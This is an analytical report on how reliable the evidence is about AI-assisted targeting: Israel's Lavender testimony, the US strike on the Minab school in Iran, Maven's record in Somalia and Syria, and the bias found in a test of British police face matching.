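Its most disputed claim is that commanders once approved 500 civilian deaths to kill one person. The military says it never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll close to that. The Times of Israel notes that no single strike is known to have killed hundreds of people, though that does not rule out an approval that forces never used. It also found that the speaker's Hebrew was vaguer than the subtitles and translates roughly as "an approval of, like, 500". The claim rests on one vague, undated recollection, which is not enough to settle whether commanders gave such an approval.

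### How much the witnesses can establish

An officer who reports taking 20 seconds to check a name is describing their own work, which outsiders could not see. But an officer may know the 10 per cent error figure only from a briefing or a colleague, without having seen the sample. The testimony is therefore better evidence of how some reviewers worked than of how often the software was wrong. It is also weak evidence of how common 20-second checks were, because the figure describes one officer's work, although TRT Haber reports it as an average.

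Only six officers came forward, and they spoke to a journalist known for criticising the war, so officers who checked targets carefully had less reason to contact him. The film has more interviewees, but they cover different subjects, from Lavender to the burning of houses, and usually have no stated role, so viewers cannot tell how many describe the same thing from their own experience. The film also builds on Abraham's earlier reporting, according to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*, and some of its speakers may have been his earlier sources. Most of the other articles about Lavender, including those by Longreads (2024) and Common Dreams, repeat the same six officers' claims and add no new evidence.

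The witnesses had little to gain from admitting to conduct that could be criminal. Abraham says some felt remorse while others spoke out of indifference or pride, which makes a shared political motive less likely. Their accounts also agree with the military's about what the tools were for. Given the risks they face, their anonymity is a poor reason to dismiss them outright, but it prevents outsiders from checking their rank, unit or dates of service. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

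### Investigations so far

Ynet's *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks* reports that after the film, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, told the military's chief lawyer to examine legal measures against those involved and possible leaks from Unit 8200, the signals-intelligence unit. He also set up a team to prepare answers to the allegations. None of these steps is an independent inquiry into how reviewers used Lavender or how often it was wrong.

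JNS's *Netanyahu calls for criminal investigation against 'NAZA' film participants* reports that in October 2026 Netanyahu asked the army, the Shin Bet security service and the attorney general to identify the participants and open a criminal investigation. In his letter, he called the film full of falsehoods but also warned that soldiers from Unit 8200 may have exposed classified information. That warning gives some support to the view that at least a few witnesses are genuine, since fabricated stories would not expose secrets. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* reports that the military had argued that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served at all.

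TRT Haber reports that, by +972's count, the military had examined about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of attacks, and no senior officer had been tried. The same report alleges that the army recorded everyone it killed on the software's recommendation as a terrorist. If that is true, the army's records would not show the software's mistakes, and an investigator would have to identify each of the dead from other evidence.

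## Reconstructions of the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Outsiders have no access to the American records on the strike, just as they have none to Israel's records on Lavender. They do have satellite images of the site going back to 2013, verified videos and counts of the dead, and descriptions of the targeting that US officials gave to reporters, mostly anonymously. This evidence is strong on what the building was, fairly good on how it became a target, and weak on what the software did.

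### The site and its database entry

The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which summarises reporting by CNN. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from 1 December 2025 showing people in front of the walled-off school. Someone had apparently repainted the school's walls and grounds since September 2024. The base had longer walls, new gates and two probable guard positions.

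A recent image would have shown a working military base with a separate school beside it, but the targeting data described an older arrangement. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" number, and that military commands and agencies must keep the intelligence on each target current. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. GAO reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

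An analyst had noticed the change at Minab, reportedly in 2019, and wrote a note that the site now seemed to include a fenced-off school. The note stayed in a separate intelligence tool and never reached the database that staff used to build the strike list. In the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing, by contrast, the databases held only the embassy's old address. The failure at Minab was partly that information did not pass between two systems, so hiring more analysts would not have fixed it if their notes went to the same place.

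### How the school reached the strike list

CNN reported in July that the platform used to develop targets showed warnings on records that were years old and needed re-verification. A senior officer had to approve adding a flagged site to the strike list, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, a Greek account of CNN's story. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved some strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

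Analysts had not managed to update every record in time. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that they updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order made some sense, because a ten-year-old position is useless for a mobile launcher but still correct for a building. However, a building's use can change, as in the warehouse example.

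SAN, Aydogan, LiFO and Common Dreams all repeat the same CNN story, which relies on three anonymous sources. US officials neither confirmed nor denied it. It is unclear whether the prompt was attached to an entry for the school building or for the whole base. If it was the base, an officer might have dismissed the warning because the base was in fact still there.

Re-verification would probably have been feasible. US forces hit 1,000 or more targets in the first 24 hours. If 300 of them had been flagged for re-verification, and an analyst had needed an hour to compare each record with a recent image, the work would have taken 300 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 25 people. Some sites would have needed more than an image. Commanders could also have left the flagged fixed sites until the second day, at the risk that Iran would move people and equipment out of them.

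Human Rights Watch (2026) lists checks that US forces had adopted in recent years to protect civilians, such as using several intelligence sources, consulting teams that advise on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that a target is a lawful military objective before approving a strike. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one before the war, and civilian-harm staff reportedly did not review the Minab target.

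The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that UN investigators found the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This does not fit neatly with the explanation that relies on an old database entry. The two accounts could both be true if recent intelligence placed the commander at the base and the old record still treated the school as part of it. If the intelligence named the school building itself, the error was different, and updating the database might not have prevented the strike.

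### The strike

Amnesty International has an image of the school and the base from 10:23 that morning, about 20 minutes before Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area. It was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian school week. Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security.

Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Newswav reports at least six precise strikes inside the base and a seventh that hit the school. Just Security describes three missiles hitting the compound in rapid succession, and Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that several Tomahawks hit the school itself. It is better established that the weapons were Tomahawks, which only the United States fired in the war. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that its operators set before launch, so a precise hit on the school, together with six on the neighbouring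 base, is strong evidence that somebody had entered the school's position as a target.

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran without giving evidence, and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, which it is not known to have. Two people briefed on the US military's preliminary findings told CNN in March that Central Command had created the strike's coordinates from outdated information supplied by the DIA (KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). NPR (2026) found the school's building on an earlier map of targets in Iran.

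Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* reports an Associated Press analysis of satellite images, which found that the school had features visible from the air that could have identified it as civilian before the attack. With hindsight, the analysts already knew which building to examine. A fair comparison would give analysts images of many buildings beside military bases, without naming the school, and count how many buildings they identified correctly with a few minutes for each.

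### How many people died

Sources disagree on how many people the strike killed. Early counts came from Iranian authorities and state media. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported on 11 March that at least 165 people had died. That month, Sara Hossain, chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, put the number at more than 168 (UN News, 2026). Later counts are lower, including one from the Minab prosecutor and another from independent investigators, both given in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The state-media total in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* differs from the one CNN used.

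| Count | Reported by | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | KSL | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities | Human Rights Watch | at least 175 | not given |
| Iranian state media | Gulf News | 168 | most |
| UN mission's chair, March | UN News | more than 168 | the vast majority |
| March press report | Bowman and colleagues | at least 165 | not given |
| Minab prosecutor | Shalev | 156 | 120 |
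| Independent investigators | Shalev | 157 | 123 |

The number 168 appears both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed, so somebody may have confused the two. It is more plausibly the total, because 168 children would be 64 per cent of the pupils on the highest estimate of attendance and 99 per cent on the lowest. The prosecutor's figures do not quite add up either. He listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which makes 155.

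Amnesty International also gives 156 dead, including 120 children. The UN mission counted at least 178 deaths in Minab and the city of Lamerd, 22 of them from another strike in Lamerd the same day, which leaves at least 156 for the school. The best available estimate is about 156 dead, including at least 120 children. NPR said in March that the strike would be among the deadliest incidents for civilians caused by US forces in 35 years, which remains plausible on the lower count.

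### Disagreement over the software

Most early accounts played down AI's role. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to a common human mistake in wartime. Former officials who spoke to Semafor that month also blamed people and outdated data.

According to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's September report, Pentagon investigators found that wrong intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of the Maven software contributed to the strike. The headline attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, a stronger claim than the summary supports. The summary also reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

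Palantir rejects the finding. Sankar, its technology chief, told CBS News in October that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong", that the likely cause was human error, and that people should wait for the final investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Sankar has an interest in the answer, and so do officials who approved the strikes. Blaming the database suits both, because no single commander or company is responsible for it.

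Whether Maven proposed the school as a target is a separate question from whether staff relied on it too much. *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, published by the little-known outlet Developments Today, claims that Maven generated the target. The same article reports that the official investigation traced the failure to outdated intelligence rather than to Maven's algorithms. There is better evidence that Maven was in general use, since five people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that both the US and Israeli militaries were running operations with it, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). None of this shows what Maven did with this particular site.

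"Generated" could also mean that Maven's image software newly identified the building, or that Maven put an existing database entry on the map, ranked it, or matched it with a missile. CNN's account that Central Command built the coordinates from DIA data fits an existing entry much better than a new identification.

The role of Claude, then Maven's language model, is even less certain. The New York Times reported that Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Developments Today describes a layer built on Claude that ranked and recommended targets. The Times's version is better sourced, but neither account establishes that Claude processed anything about Minab. A language model could have contributed to the error by summarising the old record without its date. Staff could also have prevented the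 error by using one to search analysts' notes for mentions of schools near each target, if it had access to the tool that held the note.

### Why bad data and overreliance can both be true

Suppose an army has 1,000 targets, and 20 of the database entries describe buildings that civilians have since taken over. Officers who compare every entry with a recent image might catch 90 per cent of these errors and miss two. Officers who assume the software has already checked might catch only 20 per cent and miss 16. In the second case, stale data contributes to all 16 mistaken strikes, and overreliance on the software accounts for 14 of them. An up-to-date database would have prevented all 16, however careless the officers were.

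The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies at Minab. Investigators can truthfully say that either a current record or a check of the record by staff would have prevented the strike. Both explanations fit the label "human error", since people failed to update the entry and people approved the strike. But the label leaves open whether the software made the mistake more likely, as the Vincennes' large display did by leaving out altitude.

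CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are harder to fit together. CNN's sources describe commanders who overrode a warning in the software, which is almost the opposite of trusting a machine too much. The accounts may describe different people at different stages. A commander might have dismissed the warning while the target list was being drawn up, and the site might then have appeared in Maven as an approved target. An officer planning the strike would have seen no warning and assumed that somebody had verified the building. This would be an error of omission, like the Gettysburg crew's trust in a failed identification system. No published account shows whether the warnings carried over into the screens that strike planners used, so this explanation is a guess.

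If this reconstruction is right, the simplest remedy is to show the age of the underlying intelligence next to the target at every step until someone updates that intelligence. An officer who sees "last verified 2013" beside a building has a reason to ask for a new image.

Investigators would also need to find out why staff trusted Maven as much as they reportedly did. If training or the vendor led staff to believe that Maven would catch old intelligence, they were following instructions, as the Patriot crews were in 2003. If they were trained to check dates themselves but skipped this under time pressure, the pace that commanders set probably mattered more.

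Sankar told CBS that after the strike Palantir built additional AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to double-check more of the work "outside the process that we own". In the published accounts, he gave no test results. Such agents could have caught the Minab error only if they had searched recent images or analysts' notes as well as the old database. A simple test would give the agents the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, along with several hundred other flagged sites, and count the schools they found and the military buildings they wrongly rejected. The agents might also make overreliance worse, since officers who know a program has double-checked a target have less reason to check it themselves.

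### The UN mission's conclusion

The UN Human Rights Council created the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate abuses there. In a September 2026 report, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. It reached the same conclusion about the strike in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out.

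The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor blast from the attack on the base explained the damage. Anzalone summarises this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted the school building, but the mission did not find that US commanders knew it was a school. It found that they aimed at the building without adequately verifying what it was, and it called the failure "beyond mere negligence". In the mission's view, they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. CNN's sources call the strike accidental, which is compatible with intentional targeting if the missile hit its intended coordinates but someone had misidentified the building.

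Recklessness is the difficult part because it depends on what particular people knew. The reported prompts are the best public evidence of awareness. A commander who sees that a record is years out of date and approves the strike anyway knowingly accepts some risk. But a warning on hundreds of records gives less notice of danger than a warning about one building with children outside it. The system's logs could show who saw the prompt for this site, its wording and how long they looked at it. The mission did not have the US military's cooperation, and Shalev reports that its investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. It therefore had to infer the commanders' state of mind from outside, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires. Later legal analysis would have to establish whether the conduct meets the tests for a war crime.

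White House spokesperson Anna Kelly responded that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that Iran's government was the only party to the war that had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the council over alleged anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. Neither reply, as Gulf News reports them, addressed the evidence about the school. The accusation of bias is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, in which the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity during its crackdown on protesters (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

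### The unpublished Pentagon report

The US military examined the strike quickly at first. Analysts normally assess battle damage in three phases. Within a week they had finished the first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the missile hit its intended target, and had found indications that the United States was responsible. In March the Pentagon opened a formal inquiry, known as a 15-6 investigation, and later gave it to a general from outside Central Command. Bowman and colleagues reported that it would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

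In the third phase of the damage assessment, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered this phase, according to three sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which CNN also published. The sources called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and suspected damage control. In 2025 a similar DIA review had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

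A US official gave Cohen another explanation, that the independent inquiry superseded the third phase and the two could not run at the same time. Keeping the DIA out was arguably reasonable, since the agency supplied the outdated information and would have been reviewing its own mistake. But one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have run together, with the DIA's analysis serving as evidence for the inquiry.

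The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged on 19 May that the investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports. A month later the investigation was still in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a recurrence. The US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

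Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had restricted the interview material to a few officers, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have learned from it. LiFO reports that US strikes resumed on 7 July, so the restriction probably did keep useful lessons from those commanders. Old entries for other buildings may have had the same fault, and officers without access to the interviews had to rely on press reports to learn how the first mistake happened.

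The Pentagon had not published the report by early October 2026 and has reportedly decided to wait until after the November elections. Asked in July whether he would release it, Trump said he would have to speak to the generals and doubted there could be "a conclusive report". He accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of US missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

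## Strike and casualty records where AI was introduced

To tell whether civilian deaths become more or less common once software helps to find targets, researchers have to count strikes and deaths over several years, because even a complete reconstruction of one strike cannot show a trend. The best public attempt at such a count is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, published in November. The Intercept, an American news site, ran a parallel version headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

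### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Manson's book, Maven's image software reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase that housed US special forces, in December 2017. US forces had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for over a decade, mainly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before the software arrived with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version, is the source for all the figures below except the last row, which divides deaths by strikes.

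| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support this conclusion, but they do not show that AI increased harm either. Shabibi names other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The Intercept's headline is easy to read as a stronger claim.

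Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths are therefore due to the additional strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

The higher toll per strike is also the less certain finding. The rates of one in seven and one in five correspond to about nine of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. A gap that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

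The same figures are evidence against the view that Maven made strikes much safer. If Maven had halved the share of strikes that harmed civilians, Airwars should have found about 11 such strikes in the second period instead of more than 30. Other changes would have had to nearly triple the risk to hide a benefit that large. A small benefit or a small harm could easily go undetected.

### What else changed

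Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more. Any of these changes could also have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one.

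In later years, the number of US strikes in Somalia varied more with who was president than with the spread of Maven. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing The Guardian, gives 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden and 190 since Trump returned to office. Maven spread through the whole US military, including the command responsible for Africa, during the Biden years.

The number of strikes is also difficult to interpret because Maven is meant partly to find more targets faster, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes. Comparing total deaths attributes the effects of the president's looser rules to the software, while comparing deaths per strike misses the deaths added by any strikes that happened only because the software found a target. Nobody outside the military knows how much of the increase in strikes came from the software and how much from the rules.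 US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, but Manson cautions in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that even this number "doesn't have to be because of AI".

December 2017 is also a poor starting date. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it, and that they later found, with a contractor's help, that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. An unknown share of the 153 later strikes therefore had no help from AI. If Maven had assisted one strike in ten, preventing harm in all 15 would have removed only about three of the roughly 31 harmful strikes.

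The choice of Somalia may bias the comparison. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, and she writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there. If developers try new software first where oversight is loosest, those places will look worse than others regardless of the software's effect.

The result also depends on the baseline. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites Airwars figures of 67 confirmed or alleged US actions and 59 to 157 alleged civilian deaths under Bush and Obama, and 276 actions and 134 to 174 deaths in Trump's first term. By the lower death estimates, deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. The comparison is rough because Trump took office 11 months before Maven arrived, but the change is in the opposite direction from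 the one in the two-year windows.

### Problems with the counts

Better reporting can make deaths appear to rise. Airwars took over the Somalia records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in 2019 and spent nine months reviewing them with many hundreds of new, mostly local Somali sources. Airwars (2020) estimated that 71 to 139 civilians had been killed since 2007, up from the Bureau's estimate of 10 to 58. Airwars reviewed the earlier years in the same way, which makes its two periods more comparable. But if Somalis posted fewer photographs and videos in 2016 than in 2019, the review could not make up for that difference.

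The official count of civilian deaths is too small to show whether Maven had any effect on them. In early 2020, US Africa Command still admitted only two civilian deaths in more than a decade, according to The Intercept (2020). Both came after Maven was introduced, when a woman and a child were killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018. The command at first announced five dead "terrorists" and no civilian deaths, and took a year to correct this (The Intercept, 2019).

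Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* now lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from 37 incidents, while the US military accepts five. Airwars includes a death if two or more credible sources report it and a US action nearby is likely or confirmed, while US Africa Command requires a preponderance of evidence that its own strike was responsible. The command confirmed strikes around Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025 but decided that the evidence did not link them to 10 to 12 reported civilian deaths, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. It did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses.

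It can be unclear who carried out a strike. The CIA neither confirms nor denies its attacks. *Back Again* (2023), a study based on Airwars' data, counts 329 likely US airstrikes in Somalia, of which Africa Command claimed 245. More recently, Emirati drones have reportedly been striking northern Somalia from a base that the United Arab Emirates shares with the United States (Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians*, 2026). Extending the Somalia comparison to the present would require separating those strikes from American ones.

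### The vehicle at Barisha

Unlike casualty totals, individual cases can show how a detection leads to a death. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. That night, a Syrian farm worker named Barakat and two friends were riding home from work at an olive press through the nearby village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi's account of Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm.

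The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Shabibi's article includes no Pentagon response. Bureau of AI's incident register entry, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, relies only on the Intercept article, so it adds no independent evidence.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a technical test would score it as a success. The fatal mistake was the judgement that the people inside were a threat. Without the detection, though, the car might have driven on unnoticed. Better detection can therefore increase civilian harm if the people who receive the detections do not also get better at telling farm workers from fighters.

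### The February 2024 strikes and Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examines the death of one victim, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car when a missile hit it.

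In late 2024 the US military found it "more likely than not" that the strikes had killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. A 2025 review acknowledged one civilian casualty. In January 2025 the Air Force chief of staff signed a condolence letter to al-Rawi's brother that did not mention how al-Rawi had died. The family says the US military paid them nothing, and Central Command would not comment on compensation.

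A Central Command spokesperson, asked whether AI had caused the error, first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements can be true only if the records do not show whether AI was used, in which case "no indication" is weak evidence that it was not. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

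Neither case has both an officially acknowledged death and a confirmed role for the software. At Barisha the military rejected the claim of harm, and in al-Rawi's case it accepts the death but cannot say whether AI was involved. Even if Maven found the parked car, the detection may have been accurate, and the failure may have been that nobody saw the man beside it.

### What a sound comparison would need

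The armed forces would first have to record, for every strike, whether software nominated the target, confirmed it or searched for civilians nearby. Central Command's answers about al-Rawi suggest that it does not do this reliably. The Pentagon's platform for civilian-harm data would be an obvious place to keep these records.

Analysts would also need similar strikes without AI for comparison. Kraus reports that Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018. If the sites received it at different times, analysts with the dates could compare the change in harm at each site with the change over the same months at sites still waiting for the software. This would remove much of the effect of a new president or new rules, which apply to many sites at once. Choosing at random which units receive new software first would be better still.

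Analysts should also match strikes by target and time of day. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 operations in which night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties, partly because families are at home. Software used mostly at night would look dangerous for that reason alone. The people counting the casualties should not know which strikes involved AI. They should report total harm as well as harm per strike, so that any increase in the number of strikes remains visible.

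If 20 per cent of strikes harm civilians, detecting a fall to 10 per cent with reasonable reliability takes about 200 strikes with the software and 200 without, and detecting a fall to 15 per cent takes about 900 of each. The Iran war had enough strikes, but according to Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, which leaves no comparison group. Analysts could compare targets that the software found with those already on older lists, but the first group would probably contain more vehicles and the second more buildings.

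### The claim that AI spares civilians

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply included no figures. Israel's military also says that its systems in Gaza reduce errors, but it has not published data on this.

The best-known example is the shepherd whom Maven detected much faster than an analyst had. Manson says in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that the Americans called off the strike in time, so people, not the software, saved him. The test is promising, but it is only one video, and the same ability to notice what people miss was also used before the attack at Barisha.

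Other claims concern deaths that AI supposedly would have prevented. Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for delaying the effort to put AI on drone feeds, and wrote that without the delay the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would be alive. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire accident, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but human analysts were more accurate than Maven in the Pentagon's own 2024 figures.

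In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials argue that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error because software can compare old and new satellite images in detail. But they also say that reviewers normally request this comparison only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on broader evidence, using thousands of past incidents to identify how civilians come to harm, such as when a pilot attaches information about a threat to the wrong location. Its list of errors that software might prevent is useful for deciding what to build, but does not show how many errors software has prevented or what new ones it has introduced.

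Some of these claims would be easy to test. Engineers could run Maven's current models on the Kabul drone footage, in which a child is visible before the launch, and on footage from several hundred other strikes. They could then publish how often the software detected a civilian in time and how often it reported one who was not there.

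## Audits of police and border systems, and critiques of social costs

Outsiders cannot run Maven on old drone footage and publish its mistakes. Police software is easier to examine because courts, inspectors and data regulators can demand records about it. In December 2025, the British government published the results of a test of the facial recognition software its police use.

### The British test of face matching

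The program searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, and the software returns the stored faces that look most similar. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, then an investigating officer checks the operator's choice and is supposed to look for other evidence. The Home Office reports about 25,000 searches a month in its *Summary* (2025) and describes the results as intelligence, not evidence.

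The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. According to the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. They put one picture of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and white women and men. They then searched for the volunteers using other pictures, including selfies. The right person was in the database for 3,513 searches. For another 3,914, the testers left out the volunteer's picture, so any match was wrong.

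The software ranked the right face first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a minimum score it always returns a face, even when the suspect is not in the database, so police can set one.

| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | Wrong person returned, when suspect is not in the database | Same, for Black women | Same, for white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
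| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong person in 5.5 per cent of searches for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. The rate for Black men was 0.4 per cent, so a test that reported race and sex separately would not have shown the much higher rate for Black women.

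These gaps affect how reliable a match is. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women at this threshold, and half of them are in the database. The software returns about 497 right matches and 50 wrong ones, so 9 per cent of its matches are wrong. For white women, about 0.1 per cent are wrong. An officer whose experience with white suspects has shown that matches are nearly always right will trust a match for a Black woman too much.

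A wrong match puts at risk someone else in the database who resembles the suspect. The laboratory estimated the demographic makeup of the people wrongly matched if the suspects' pictures mirrored recent arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9 per cent of the wrong top matches, although they made up 1 per cent of the arrests. White men would make up 29 per cent, compared with 69 per cent of the arrests. The real gap is probably narrower, because the test database held equal numbers from each group and the police database presumably does not.

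In other ways the test was easier than police work. The pictures were mostly sharp, and the database was less than a hundredth of the size of the real one. A larger database contains more people who happen to look like the suspect. If every extra photograph added the same small risk, the 0.2 per cent rate at a threshold of 0.85 would grow to almost 20 per cent. This crude estimate suggests that the published rates understate those in national searches. The laboratory also did not test the officers' review of matches, so nobody knows how many wrong matches they would have caught.

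### A correction that police reversed

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council lowered the threshold again within weeks.

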